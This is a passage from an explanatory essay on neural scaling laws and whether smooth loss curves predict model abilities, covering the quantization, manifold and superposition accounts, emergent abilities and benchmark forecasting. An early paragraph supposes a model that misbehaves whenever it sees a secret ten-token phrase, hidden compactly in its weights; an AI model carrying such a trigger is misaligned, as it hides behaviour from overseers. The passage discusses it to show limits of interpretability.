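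The trend faded when the distances also had to match, but the stricter settings require very close agreement. If the length of a shared link differs by 10 per cent between the two networks, the link counts for 0.91 of a full match at the loosest setting and less than 0.0001 at the middle setting. The original hypothesis implies that distances agree, as *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) points out, so it looks doubtful in its full form.

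*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) raises the more general worry that the apparent convergence may partly reflect spurious correlations. The agreement about neighbours remained after shuffling, which controls for chance similarity, but shuffling can't rule out that two networks learned the same misleading pattern from their data.

The surviving agreement counts against the idea that training produces arbitrary computations. But this agreement is about how networks arrange their inputs, and two networks could both represent two requests as similar and still respond to them differently. Like loss, it is also an average over many items.

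### How far the premise holds

A complete description of a large language model has to be long, because the model stores many facts that can't be derived from anything else. Nobody has shown that its algorithms also lack a compact account. Researchers have compact accounts of small networks whose tasks have known mathematics, but only partial accounts of large ones. We would see the same results if large networks were mostly irreducible, with a few parts that can be explained, or if the tools were simply immature. One model of scaling assumes that a network's loss is a sum over many separate skills. If that is right, some skills may have a compact account while others don't.

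Nguyen's result slightly favours the explanation that the tools are immature. Simon and colleagues expect their theory to break down in many small or handcrafted cases, and compact accounts may exist mainly in those same cases.

Even a compact account of the algorithms might not settle whether a model is aligned. Suppose a model misbehaves whenever it sees one particular phrase of ten random tokens. Specifying the phrase takes about 156 bits, which would fit in 78 weights at 2 bits per parameter. The model could recognise the phrase with the same mechanism it uses to recall birthdays. A researcher who understood that mechanism perfectly would still not know the phrase was there unless they had read through everything stored in the weights.

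## What a smooth loss curve reveals about the computations beneath it

A network's loss can fall smoothly even if it is a sum over millions of unrelated skills. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) show how this could work in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*. They call the skills quanta, after Max Planck's discrete packets of energy. A quantum might be a single fact, a rule of grammar or a method for adding numbers, and in their model a network either has it or lacks it.

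### Skills learned in order of use

Michaud and colleagues rank the skills by how often they are useful, and assume that the share of predictions relying on the skill ranked $k$ is

$$p_k = \frac{k^{-(\alpha+1)}}{\zeta(\alpha+1)}.$$

Here $\zeta(\alpha+1)$ is the sum of $k^{-(\alpha+1)}$ over all ranks, which makes the shares add up to one. Word frequencies in ordinary text follow a similar power law. Each prediction relies on one skill, and its average loss is $b$ if the network lacks that skill and $a$ if it has it. Training reaches the most used skills first, because they lower the average loss the most. A network with the first $n$ skills therefore has a loss of

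$$L_n = a + (b-a)\sum_{k>n} p_k \approx a + \frac{b-a}{\alpha\,\zeta(\alpha+1)}\,n^{-\alpha}.$$

The approximation replaces the sum over the missing skills with the area under the curve $x^{-(\alpha+1)}$ from $n$ onwards, which is $n^{-\alpha}/\alpha$.

If $\alpha = 0.5$, then $\zeta(1.5)$ is about 2.6, so the most common skill accounts for 38 per cent of all uses and the millionth most common for about 4 parts in 10 billion. If having a skill saves 5 nats whenever it is needed, learning the millionth one lowers the average loss by about two billionths of a nat, which is too little to see on a graph. All the skills beyond the millionth still add up to about 0.08 per cent of uses, so there is always something left to learn. Doubling the number of skills learned reduces the excess loss (the part above the floor $a$) to about 71 per cent of its previous value, and halving it takes four times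 as many skills.

To get a scaling law for model size, Michaud and colleagues assume that every skill takes up the same number of parameters. The number of skills learned is then proportional to $N$, and the exponent for parameters is $\alpha$. For data, they assume that a network can learn a skill only after training on some fixed number of examples of it. A dataset of $D$ tokens contains about $Dp_k$ examples of the skill ranked $k$, so the number of skills learned grows as $D^{1/(\alpha+1)}$ and the exponent for data is $\alpha/(\alpha+1)$, which is one third when $\alpha = 0.5$.

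Nothing in the derivation depends on what the skills are. The millionth could be an elegant algorithm and the next one a footballer's birthday.

### Testing the model

Michaud and colleagues first built a task in which their assumptions about the data hold by design. It has 500 subtasks, each of which is to determine whether three particular bits in a string of 100 contain an odd or even number of ones. Extra bits indicate which subtask applies, and the subtasks differ in frequency according to the power law with $\alpha = 0.4$. When they trained small networks on this mixture, the loss on each subtask stayed flat for a while and then dropped, at a different time for each subtask. The average loss over all 500 fell smoothly, roughly as a power law.

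The model described the mechanism correctly but predicted the exponents less well, even though the task was designed around it. The predicted exponent for training steps was 0.29, and the measured one was about 0.45. Part of this gap arose because networks learned the rare subtasks faster than expected. The time to learn a subtask scaled as its frequency to the power $-0.81$ instead of $-1$, but this alone would raise the predicted exponent only to about 0.35.

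For language, Michaud and colleagues used Pythia, a family of open models, and recorded the loss on each of about 10 million tokens. Most tokens had almost no loss. The average came mainly from tokens with a loss of 5 to 10 bits, meaning the model gave the correct token a probability between 1 in 32 and about 1 in 1,000. On a few tokens the loss dropped suddenly at a particular model size, as the hypothesis of separate skills would suggest, but on most it fell at several sizes. They call the sudden cases monogenic, like a trait that depends on one gene, and the gradual ones polygenic. The polygenic category lets the hypothesis account for gradual improvement, but it also makes the hypothesis harder to refute, because a token that depends on enough skills would improve as smoothly as one with no discrete skills behind it. Some of the sudden drops could also be noise, since there was only one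 training run at each size.

Michaud and colleagues then tried to identify the skills. For 10,000 tokens that the smallest Pythia model predicted well, they computed the gradient, the direction in which changing the weights would affect the loss on that token fastest. They grouped tokens with similar gradients, since these probably rely on the same parts of the network. Many of the groups made sense, such as one for continuing a sequence of numbers. The measured exponent for parameters was 0.083, so if the skills account for the scaling law, the sizes of the groups should fall with rank at a slope of about $-1.08$. The actual slope was $-1.24$, with an uncertainty that they put at 0.2 or more.

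This is a weak confirmation. In the task with 500 subtasks, where the true slope was $-1.4$, the same method gave $-1.1$. The expected slope is doubtful too. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* refits the Pythia losses with a floor, which Michaud and colleagues had left out, and the exponent nearly doubles. An uncertainty of 0.2 around $-1.24$ is consistent with $-1.08$, with the slope implied by the refitted exponent, and even with the $-1.35$ that Chinchilla's exponent would imply.

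The two exponents provide a sharper test. If the parameter exponent is $\alpha$, the model predicts a data exponent of $\alpha/(\alpha+1)$, which is always smaller. The original Chinchilla values, 0.34 for parameters and 0.28 for data, fit this quite well, since the predicted data exponent is 0.25. But in the corrected values, 0.35 for parameters and 0.37 for data, the data exponent is larger. Michaud and colleagues thought the exponents from many studies were too messy to settle the question, but the Chinchilla correction came after their paper and counts against the simplest version of the model.

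Later work has questioned other assumptions. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) objects that the quanta that researchers find often don't correspond to interpretable skills, and that the model ignores how skills build on one another. Michaud and colleagues had already suggested that a hierarchy of skills might be more realistic, and thought their riskiest assumption was that everything a network learns is discrete. *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (2024) suggests that networks learn quanta gradually and in parallel. In the model's favor, *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026) cites recent evidence that a language model's loss on separate groups of examples shows breakthroughs that are hidden in the average loss.

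*Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) offers a repair that looks promising, letting model size and the amount of unique data jointly limit the number of skills. A larger network then gains more when it has more data to learn from. Videau and colleagues measured this interaction, which the Chinchilla formula leaves out.

### Carving up a manifold

A power law can also arise without separate skills. Photographs of a cup taken from every side differ in thousands of pixels, but two angles are enough to identify each one. The photographs lie on a two-dimensional manifold, a curved surface inside the much larger space of possible images. Sharma and Kaplan (2020), in *A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold*, propose that a network maps its inputs to a manifold of $d$ dimensions and uses extra parameters to divide this manifold into smaller pieces.

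Suppose the pieces are cubes with sides of length $s$. Covering the manifold takes about $s^{-d}$ of them, so $N \propto s^{-d}$. Within each piece the network fits a flat approximation to a smooth function, as networks of ReLU neurons do, and the error of a flat approximation is proportional to $s^2$. The loss is roughly the square of the error, so

$$L \propto s^4 \propto N^{-4/d}.$$

With eight dimensions, halving the side of every cube takes $2^8 = 256$ times as many parameters and cuts the loss by a factor of 16, which gives an exponent of one half. This also explains why some power laws hold over such a wide range of parameter counts. In high dimensions, even a modest improvement in resolution requires several orders of magnitude more parameters.

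The prediction did well in controlled experiments. Sharma and Kaplan trained student networks to imitate teacher networks whose outputs depended on between 2 and 19 inputs. They measured $d$ separately, from the distances between neighbouring points in the trained networks' internal activity, and it was almost exactly 4 divided by the exponent. The relation also held for a simple image classifier. When they added the outputs of separate teacher networks with three and six inputs, the exponent followed the larger dimension instead of the total, as the theory had predicted, because the student could learn the parts independently.

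The theory did less well on language. The exponent of 0.076 from Kaplan and colleagues implies 53 dimensions, but Sharma and Kaplan measured more than 90 in GPT-2. Strictly, the theory predicts only that the exponent is at least $4/d$, since a function with special structure can be easier to learn than a generic one, and 0.076 is indeed more than 4/90. But any exponent above 0.044 would satisfy that inequality, so it isn't much of a test. The gap has since widened, because Chinchilla's corrected exponent, which comes from a formula with a floor, implies only 11 or 12 dimensions. The measurement of dimension is also unreliable above about 20, so it is hard to tell whether the theory or the measurement is wrong.

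*Explaining Neural Scaling Laws* (Bahri, Dyer and colleagues, 2021) extended the idea to the amount of data. It calls a network resolution-limited when its loss depends on how finely it can resolve the manifold. It also describes a variance-limited regime, where the loss approaches its value at infinite width or infinite data, and the exponent does not depend on the manifold.

### Too many features for the space

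A language model has to represent more than fifty thousand tokens, and many more abstract concepts, as directions in a space of at most a few thousand dimensions, so the directions can't all be at right angles to each other. Researchers call this superposition. Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) argue in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* that it produces the scaling law.

The squared coordinates of a unit vector in $m$ dimensions add up to one, so for a random vector each averages $1/m$. The overlap of two random unit vectors is the coordinate of one along the other, so its square also averages $1/m$. If the model reads out one feature and picks up a little of every other active feature that overlaps with it, the squared error should fall as $1/m$. Doubling the width $m$ then halves this part of the loss, largely regardless of which features are common and which are rare.

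Liu and colleagues tested this in a small network that compresses a long list of features into $m$ numbers and is trained to reconstruct the list from them. They controlled the amount of superposition by adjusting weight decay. With little superposition, the network represented only the most common features, and the loss was the total frequency of the rest. This is the same sum as in the quantization model, and it gives the same exponent $\alpha$ if the frequencies follow a power law. With strong superposition, the loss followed a power law for all three kinds of frequency distribution they tried. The exponent was about 1 unless the frequencies fell very steeply, in which case it was $2\alpha$.

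In four families of language models, with up to 70 billion parameters, the squared overlaps between the vectors for different tokens fell roughly as $1/m$, where $m$ is the model's width. The exponent relating loss to width was $0.91 \pm 0.04$, and the exponent inferred for Chinchilla was $0.88 \pm 0.06$. Both are close to 1, but differ from it by slightly more than the stated errors. Wider models in these families are usually deeper too, so the fit does not show that width alone explains the improvement. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) adds that the overlaps come from the model's last layer, where it turns its internal activity into predictions, so they do not show what drives the loss in the rest of the network.

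Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, have since turned this into a much bolder claim. They write the loss as

$$L = L_0 + c_1\,\ell^{-1} + c_2\,m^{-1} + c_3\,\tau^{-1/3},$$

where $\tau$ is training time weighted by the learning rate, $m$ is the width, $\ell$ is the number of layers and $L_0$ is the floor. They attribute the power of one third to the softmax function, which turns a network's scores into probabilities and responds very unevenly when one answer is almost certain. The $\ell^{-1}$ term appears if the layers do similar jobs and average out one another's errors. In their view, the data and the design of the network change the four constants but leave the exponents alone. Physicists say that such systems belong to the same universality class, as when quite different materials obey the same law near a critical temperature.

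A transformer of width $m$ and depth $\ell$ has about $N = 12m^2\ell$ parameters. At the best shape, width grows in proportion to depth, so $N$ grows as $m^3$ and the loss falls as $N^{-1/3}$. With one-pass training, where more steps mean more data, the exponent for data is also one third. Both exponents are close to the corrected Chinchilla values, and Liu and Gore found good fits to three families of models. But Mlodozeniec and Frei showed that good fits are easy to find for such curves, and Liu and Gore acknowledge that the hypothesis needs more verification.

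### Exponents from the statistics of language

Each of the three accounts includes a quantity that is hard to measure independently in real text: the frequency of skills, the dimension of a manifold or the number of features. *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues, 2026) uses only measurable quantities. Its theory covers networks limited by data, not by size or computing power.

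It starts from the fact that words influence later words, but more weakly with distance. Let the correlation between tokens $n$ places apart fall as $n^{-\beta}$. In a dataset of $P$ tokens, random fluctuations in the counts are about $P^{-1/2}$, so a correlation is detectable only while $n^{-\beta}$ exceeds that. The longest useful context is therefore

$$n^* \propto P^{1/(2\beta)}.$$

A longer context makes the next token easier to predict. If the gap between the remaining uncertainty and its floor shrinks with context length $n$ as $n^{-\gamma}$, then substituting $n^*$ for $n$ gives an excess loss proportional to $P^{-\gamma/(2\beta)}$.

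For TinyStories, a collection of simple stories written by language models, the measured values were $\gamma = 0.325$ and $\beta = 0.88$. The predicted exponent is therefore $0.325/1.76$, or about 0.185. Doubling the data should extend the useful context by 48 per cent and reduce the excess loss by 12 per cent. For a set of Wikipedia articles, the predicted exponent was 0.141. Exponents fitted to real training runs agreed with both predictions, within the uncertainties, over most of the range tested. The theory also predicts that the learning curves for different context lengths coincide after rescaling, and they did.

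At least for data, this comes close to the prediction of exponents that Simon and colleagues ask for, and it has no adjustable constants. Counting every long context is infeasible, so Cagnetta and colleagues estimated $\gamma$ from the losses of well-trained networks, which means the prediction isn't quite from text alone. Networks of several designs gave consistent values, which suggests that $\gamma$ is a property of the text. The theory also assumes that a network quickly learns to use whatever context is detectable, and Cagnetta and colleagues expect this to fail for shallow networks. Their experiments reached contexts of only a few tens of tokens, whereas current models use more than 100,000.

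The exponent differs between two datasets and neither value is near one third, which seems to conflict with Liu and Gore. But Liu and Gore and Cagnetta and colleagues could both be right, because they describe different regimes. Liu and Gore describe single-pass training, where the number of steps is the bottleneck, while Cagnetta and colleagues describe networks that have learned what they can from a limited dataset.

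### Power laws without power laws in the data

*On the origin of neural scaling laws* removed the structure that most of these theories rely on. Its training data were random walks among 8,192 points, joined at random by about 50,000 links. Each step moves to a neighbouring point, with all neighbours equally likely, and the network has to predict the next point. How often the walk visits each point or uses each link does not follow a power law. The data also have no obvious manifold, since the points are just labels.

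The loss of two-layer transformers followed power laws anyway, with exponents of about 1.03 for parameters and 0.75 for data. The best exponential fits had squared errors about 7 and 24 times as large, respectively. For comparison, counting how often each point follows another gives an exponent of 1 for data. So a smooth scaling law doesn't require a power law in the frequency of skills, though such a power law may be enough to produce one.

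The same paper then made its data more like language in stages. The exponent for parameters was 0.98 on text generated from the frequencies of token pairs, 0.55 on text from a one-layer transformer, and 0.50 on text from a two-layer one. The exponent for data changed much less, from 0.55 to 0.46. The structure of the data therefore affects at least one exponent, which contradicts a strict reading of universality. However, Liu and Gore intend their formula for large, well-trained networks.

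The training method may also affect the exponent. On real text, the exponent for parameters was about 0.35 with the standard way of scaling initial weights and learning rates, and about 0.5 with the Maximal Update Parameterization. The paper calls this evidence preliminary, and the two sets of runs also differed in batch size and context length. If the result holds, the exponent depends on more than the data, and engineers could improve it.

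### One curve, several mechanisms

These results support part of the hope for a macroscopic theory. To derive the curve from separate skills, we need to know how often each skill is useful and how many parameters it takes up, but not how it works. A network made of the irregular pieces of computation that Wolfram compares to found stones could have as regular a loss curve as one made of tidy algorithms. Michaud and colleagues hope that a theory of quanta could serve as a statistical physics of deep learning, linking the weights to overall performance.

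For the same reason, nobody can work backwards from the curve to the computations. Suppose a laboratory measures an exponent of one third for parameters, close to Chinchilla's. Each account can explain it:

| Account | What an exponent of one third would mean | Effect of making rare skills rarer still |
|---|---|---|
| Separate skills | The use of skills falls as $k^{-4/3}$ | The exponent rises |
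| Manifold | The data have 12 dimensions | None, if the dimension stays the same |
| Superposition | Width and depth grow in proportion | The constants change but the exponent does not, unless the fall is very steep |

The accounts may also be compatible. *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* derives both the skills picture and the manifold picture as limiting cases of one model, so they could apply to different data or at different scales.

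To tell the accounts apart, researchers need to change the supposed cause while holding everything else fixed, as in the last column of the table. Liu and colleagues did this in their small network by varying the frequencies of the features. Doing it with language models would mean training several series of them on texts that differ only in how quickly the frequency of skills falls. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* proposes a similar test for overlaps, by checking whether they predict how the loss changes when the width or feature statistics change. For separate skills, the most direct evidence would come from repeating the training at each size with different random seeds. If a token's loss drops because the network has acquired a skill, the drop should be abrupt in every run, and averaging the runs should not reveal gradual progress hidden by noise.

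If networks learn discrete skills, someone who knew how often a skill helps to predict the training text could estimate when a network will acquire it. For example, if every skill takes the same number of examples to learn, a skill that is half as common needs twice as much data. If networks instead gradually refine a smooth manifold, there may be no moment of acquisition to forecast.

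## Whether predictable loss means predictable behaviour

Some abilities of language models seemed to appear suddenly as the models grew larger. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) collected dozens of cases where models did no better than chance up to a certain size and much better beyond it. They called these abilities emergent and argued that nobody could have predicted them by extrapolating from smaller models. For example, GPT-3 scored close to zero on a test of simple arithmetic over several orders of magnitude of training computation, then improved sharply at 13 billion parameters. Google's LaMDA models improved only at 68 billion.

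Results on Word in Context, which tests whether a model can tell if a word has the same meaning in two sentences, show how wrong a forecast could be. The largest GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, did no better than guessing. Its developers suspected that the architecture or the training objective was the cause, and suggested trying a different kind of model. But PaLM, a later model, beat chance without those changes once it had 540 billion parameters. If dangerous abilities can appear this way, a developer could forecast a new model's loss perfectly and still get no warning of them.

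### Ten tokens in a row

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that the jumps come from the way researchers keep score. Suppose a correct answer has $n$ tokens, and the model's loss on each is $\ell$. It then gives each correct token a probability of $p = e^{-\ell}$. If its mistakes are independent, the chance of getting the whole answer right is

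$$p^n = e^{-n\ell}.$$

For an answer of ten tokens, this gives:

| Chance of getting each token right | Average number of wrong tokens | Chance of getting the whole answer right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 5 | 0.1% |
| 0.65 | 3.5 | 1.3% |
| 0.80 | 2 | 11% |
| 0.95 | 0.5 | 60% |

Each step removes the same number of mistakes, but most of the gain in whole answers comes in the last step, from 0.80 to 0.95. A tester who asked a hundred questions would probably get no correct answers from the model in the first row, and might conclude that it lacks the ability.

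Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo tested this by having GPT-3 models multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit ones. When they counted wrong tokens instead of wrong answers, the jumps turned into steady improvement. With more test questions, even the smallest models did better than chance. On BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tests, they found that more than 92 per cent of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under just two metrics, both all-or-nothing. That figure would mean less if most of the tests use those two metrics anyway. The LaMDA results are more convincing, because the model's jumps disappeared on the same tasks under a metric that gives credit for the probability it assigns to the right answer.

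Wei and colleagues had already called this account "at best an incomplete explanation", because some jumps occurred on tests where the model only has to choose between a few answers. They had also checked the loss on six of the tasks. It improved even among small models whose scores were still at chance, but it didn't show at what size the scores would start to rise.

Some thresholds are real. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) describes a retrieval task that a transformer needs a minimum number of layers to solve at a given difficulty. The task is artificial, so it doesn't show how many of the jumps reported in 2022 had a similar cause. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) concludes that smoother metrics remove some of the jumps and that others remain, partly as differences between training runs. *Agentic Large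 Language Models* still describes the suddenness of the jumps as contested.

For forecasting, how much a small error in the loss changes the predicted score matters more than whether the curve is smooth. By the formula above, an error of 0.01 nats per token changes the score by about 10 per cent if the answer has ten tokens, and by a factor of 2.7 if it has a hundred. If a thousand tokens must all be right, even an error of 0.004 nats, about the margin of the Marin team's forecast, changes the score by a factor of about 55. The effect is smaller on real tasks, because there are often many acceptable answers and a model that works in steps can correct its mistakes. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo also admit that mistakes aren't really independent. Still, a very good forecast of loss can easily lead to a poor forecast of success at a long task.

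### Probability on the wrong answers

Multiple-choice tests should be easier to forecast, since the model needs to get only one thing right. In practice they have been hard to forecast too, and Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) worked out a reason in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*

On such a test, the tester usually looks up the probability that the model gives to each of the listed answers, and counts the question as correct if the right answer has the highest. Suppose a question has four choices, and a smaller and a larger model give them these probabilities:

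| | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Most probable wrong answer | 0.015 | 0.05 |
| The other two wrong answers together | 0.015 | 0.02 |
| Loss on the right answer, in nats | 3.91 | 3.22 |
| Right answer's share of the four | 40% | 36% |
| Score | 1 | 0 |

The probabilities add up to much less than one because each model also assigns probability to everything else that could come next. The larger model gives the right answer twice the probability, so it has a lower loss, which depends only on the first row. But the score depends on the first three rows, and the larger model gets the question wrong because it has learned to give one of the wrong answers an even higher probability.

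The right answer's share of the probability among the four options doesn't determine whether the model picks it, either. A right answer with 40 per cent is the top choice if the other three have 20 per cent each, but not if one of them has all of the remaining 60.

Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues traced this loss of information through five families of models and twelve benchmarks. For each question, they calculated the correlation between the models' scores and the amount of computation used to train them. On ARC-Challenge, a set of difficult school science questions, the correlation was above 0.75 for about 90 per cent of the questions when the score was the log-probability of the right answer. That fell to only 40 per cent when the score was the right answer's share of the total probability given to the listed choices. Scoring each answer as right or wrong weakened the correlations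 further.

They also tried the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between the probability given to each choice and its correct value, one for the right answer and zero for the others. This smooth metric had made LaMDA's jumps disappear in the 2023 paper. It hardly helped with forecasting, because it also depends on the probabilities given to the wrong answers. Changing the metric can therefore make a jump look gentler without making it easier to forecast.

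The researchers argue that these fluctuations don't cancel out over a whole benchmark, because moving probability from one wrong answer to another matters only if one of them is close to overtaking the right one. Averaging over thousands of questions does smooth out chance variation on individual questions, but the average score still depends on how often a wrong answer is more probable than the right one, and the average loss doesn't determine that. The probabilities of right and wrong answers tend to rise together as models grow, so it may be possible to fit a curve for each wrong answer. But for a given probability on the right answer, the probability on the wrong ones varied by several orders of magnitude.

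### From loss to tasks

Despite these problems, we can still infer a good deal about what a model can do from its loss. Several groups have found that two models with the same loss tend to do about equally well on other tasks, even if one reached that loss by being larger and the other by training on more data. In this respect loss resembles temperature, since a gas's later behaviour depends on its temperature and not on how it was heated.

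Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, tested how far this goes. A downstream task is anything people want from a model beyond predicting text, such as answering questions. The usual law for such a task is

$$y = a\,e^{cx} + b,$$

where $x$ is the loss on some held-out text, $y$ is the score, and $a$, $b$ and $c$ are constants fitted to the data. If $c = 1$, the score is a straight line in perplexity, the measure whose percentage changes Yudkowsky thought told him so little.

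In published results for 46 tasks, they found that this kind of law fitted 18, or 39 per cent. On the other 28, scores fell as the loss improved, rose and then fell, varied too much to show a clear curve, showed no trend, or rose sharply after a long flat stretch. Most of these 28 tasks were well-known benchmarks.

The choice of text for measuring the loss also matters. Lourie and colleagues compared models trained on C4, a collection of web pages, with models trained on another collection, RedPajama. At the same loss on C4, the RedPajama models did better on a test of answering questions in conversation, but at the same loss on computer code, the C4 models did better. A likely reason is that RedPajama contains code and C4 contains very little, so the C4 models predict code badly for reasons unrelated to conversation. Loss is an average over a particular text, and only part of that text may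 be relevant to the task.

Even the same task can follow a different curve in another laboratory. Scores on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, rose and fell as loss improved in one set of experiments but followed a clean law in another. The two sets differed in model design, question wording and the number of answer choices.

The 39 per cent figure describes one collection of models and tasks, and Lourie and colleagues say that better methods may improve on current practice. Some tasks may also seem to follow no law only because the models were all similar. BoolQ, a test with yes-or-no questions, showed no trend in one set of experiments but showed one in the other, which covered a wider range of losses. For these reasons, the paper doesn't prove that most abilities are unpredictable. It does show that a developer can't assume a task follows a law without checking at model sizes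 where the results are already known.

### A few dimensions of ability

A model's score on one test may be easier to predict from its scores on other tests than from loss or computing power. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) tried this in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, using published models instead of training their own. They collected the scores of 77 models from 21 families on eight benchmarks, in areas such as general knowledge, mathematics and programming. They then used principal component analysis to find the weighted combinations of scores that account for most of the differences between models.

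Three combinations accounted for about 97 per cent of the variation, and the first alone for nearly 80 per cent. The first is roughly an average of all the scores, the second emphasises mathematics and code, and the third mainly reflects programming. Within each family, the first combination rose linearly with the logarithm of training computation, but the same amount of computation produced more ability in some families than in others.

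Ruan and colleagues write a model's score on a new task as

$$\text{score} \approx \sigma(\beta_1 S_1 + \beta_2 S_2 + \beta_3 S_3 + \alpha), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}},$$

where $S_1$, $S_2$ and $S_3$ are the model's values on the three combinations and the other constants come from fitting. The function $\sigma$ is an S-shaped curve between zero and one. Suppose that $z$ rises by 2 with every tenfold increase in computation, starting from $-4$. The score then goes from 2 per cent to 12, 50, 88 and 98. With only five models, each ten times the size of the last, this smooth curve would look like a sudden jump in the middle.

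For most tests, they fitted the curve to 47 weaker models, trained with no more computation than Llama-2 7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, and checked it on 30 stronger ones. The tests included four BIG-Bench tasks that Wei and colleagues had listed as emergent. The curves predicted the stronger models' scores well, often including the point where scores began to rise sharply, even though the weaker models mostly scored only slightly above chance. For the two arithmetic tasks, they fitted the curve only to models trained with at most a quarter of the usual computation limit, because too many models under the usual limit had already mastered the tasks. Forecasts based on training computation alone had much larger errors.

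"Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance" published its formulas in May 2024. Four months later, their predictions held up on 20 new models, even Llama 3.1-405B, which has 58 times as many parameters as Llama-2 7B. In a separate test, a formula came close to predicting how well GPT-4 and Claude 2 would do as agents, which take a series of actions to complete a task, although every model used to fit it was more than 10 per cent behind.

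This is the best evidence so far that scores on complicated tasks follow simple laws. But the method predicts a new model's score on one task from that same model's scores on other tasks. Forecasting a model that doesn't exist yet requires first forecasting $S_1$, $S_2$ and $S_3$ from the computation it will use, and the errors of the two steps add up. The small number of dimensions is also less surprising than it sounds, since there were only eight benchmarks and the models ranged from very weak to very strong. The method is probably most useful after training, when a developer has run the cheap tests and wants to predict the results of the expensive ones.

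### The Epoch index

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI, combines many benchmarks into one number, the Epoch Capabilities Index. On this scale, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, has a value of 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, has a value of 150. These values mean little by themselves, so Epoch fits an S-shaped curve for each benchmark that gives the expected score of a model with a given index.

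The highest index of any model has risen fairly steadily. Epoch AI puts the rise at 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which write out a long chain of steps before they answer. The highest index rose 12.5 points in the ten months from GPT-5 to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, or about 15 points a year. The rate up to Claude Fable 5 is about 13 points a year if measured from OpenAI's o1, released in December 2024, and about 18 if measured from GPT-5 Pro, released in October 2025. A leading model's index is uncertain by about 3 points in either direction, which is two or three months of progress.

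The steadiness depends on where the line starts. Models without this kind of reasoning improved by 6 points a year. The best of them scored about 133 in September 2024. Extending their trend to June 2026 gives about 143, but the actual figure was 162. The new way of training changed the slope, and nothing in the earlier trend indicated that it would. Before the change, GPT-4 had held the top score for almost a year, until Claude 3 Opus passed it by 0.3 points.

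The trend also describes only the best models. GPT-5.5 Instant, released in May 2026, scored about 144, a level the leading models had passed more than a year earlier.

A single index makes sense only if models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others. Across 17 benchmarks, Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73. It was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 for those in different ones. But these figures may overstate how much we can learn about current models from the index. As Epoch AI points out, models released years apart perform differently on almost any task, so including them raises the correlations, even between benchmarks that rank today's leading models differently.

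Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* finds that some of what the index leaves out follows a weaker second dimension. Models score high on this dimension if they are good at agentic tasks but bad at vision and mathematics. Its statistical significance is borderline. If it is real, two models with the same index could be good at quite different things, and a safety team would want to know which had the stronger agentic abilities.

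A composite index can also keep rising while one ability stays poor. In July 2026, Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) announced a benchmark based on a complicated board game, which tests whether a system improves with repeated attempts. The early results suggested that AI systems struggle to learn from experience, although the index had risen by about 26 points in under two years. More worryingly, one dangerous ability could improve quickly without much changing an average over dozens of benchmarks. Epoch describes its method as "just an early attempt" at stitching benchmarks together.

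### Scores and abilities

All of these laws predict test scores, but in *Is the Scaling Hypothesis Falsifiable?*, Rushing and Gomez-Lavin (2024) ask whether the scores measure abilities at all. They separate the weak claim that loss falls as a power law with computation from the strong claim that new cognitive abilities appear unexpectedly as the loss falls. An experiment could refute the weak claim, but they think it is uninteresting by itself, because people care about loss only if it is connected with what a model can do. They argue that no experiment could refute the strong claim, because it leaves open which abilities will appear and when.

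Researchers often connect the two claims through compression. To predict text well without memorising it, a model must summarise the regularities behind it, and the best summary might be a model of the world that produced the text. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin accept that some evidence supports this. For instance, a network trained on moves from the board game Othello builds an internal picture of the board and uses it to choose moves. But nobody has shown that a model that reaches a particular loss will have a particular ability.

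They also doubt that tests designed for people measure the same thing in machines. Psychologists trust a human intelligence test partly because people who do well on it also do well on other tests of reasoning, and partly because there is a plausible explanation of why humans would need to reason. Similarly, great apes have to cooperate and compete, so it makes sense to test whether they understand what others are thinking. No one has a similar explanation of what a language model's abilities are for.

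Part of this criticism now looks weaker. The critics recommended that researchers publish predictions in advance, and Ruan and colleagues did so. Epoch's correlations also suggest that model benchmarks agree with one another fairly well. Still, agreement between tests doesn't prove that they measure an ability. Among children of different ages, height and vocabulary are correlated because both increase with age, but height isn't a measure of vocabulary. Benchmark scores might be correlated mainly because newer models are better at everything.

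For alignment, this criticism matters most when a developer uses a low score to argue that a model is safe. If the test doesn't measure the ability in question, an accurate forecast of the score gives no reassurance.

### The forecasts so far

The forecasts differ a lot in what they start from and how far ahead they reach:

| Target | Starting point | Reach | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final loss of Marin's largest Delphi run | Loss of smaller runs | 300 times the computation | Within 0.2 per cent |
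| Four tasks once called emergent | The same model's scores on other benchmarks | From models trained with no more computation than Llama-2 7B up to Llama 3.1-405B | Much smaller errors than forecasts from computation |
| Agent scores of GPT-4 and Claude 2 | The same model's scores on other benchmarks | More than 10 per cent above the models used in the fit | Close |
| Scores on 46 downstream tasks | Loss on held-out text | Within one collection of models | Law fits 18 tasks |

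Only loss can be forecast accurately for much larger runs using smaller runs alone. The forecasts of complicated tasks are impressive, but they need a finished model to test. Forecasts of how a model that doesn't exist yet will perform on a particular task have a mixed record, and a developer would be wise to assume that such a forecast could be badly wrong until forecasting has worked for that task before.

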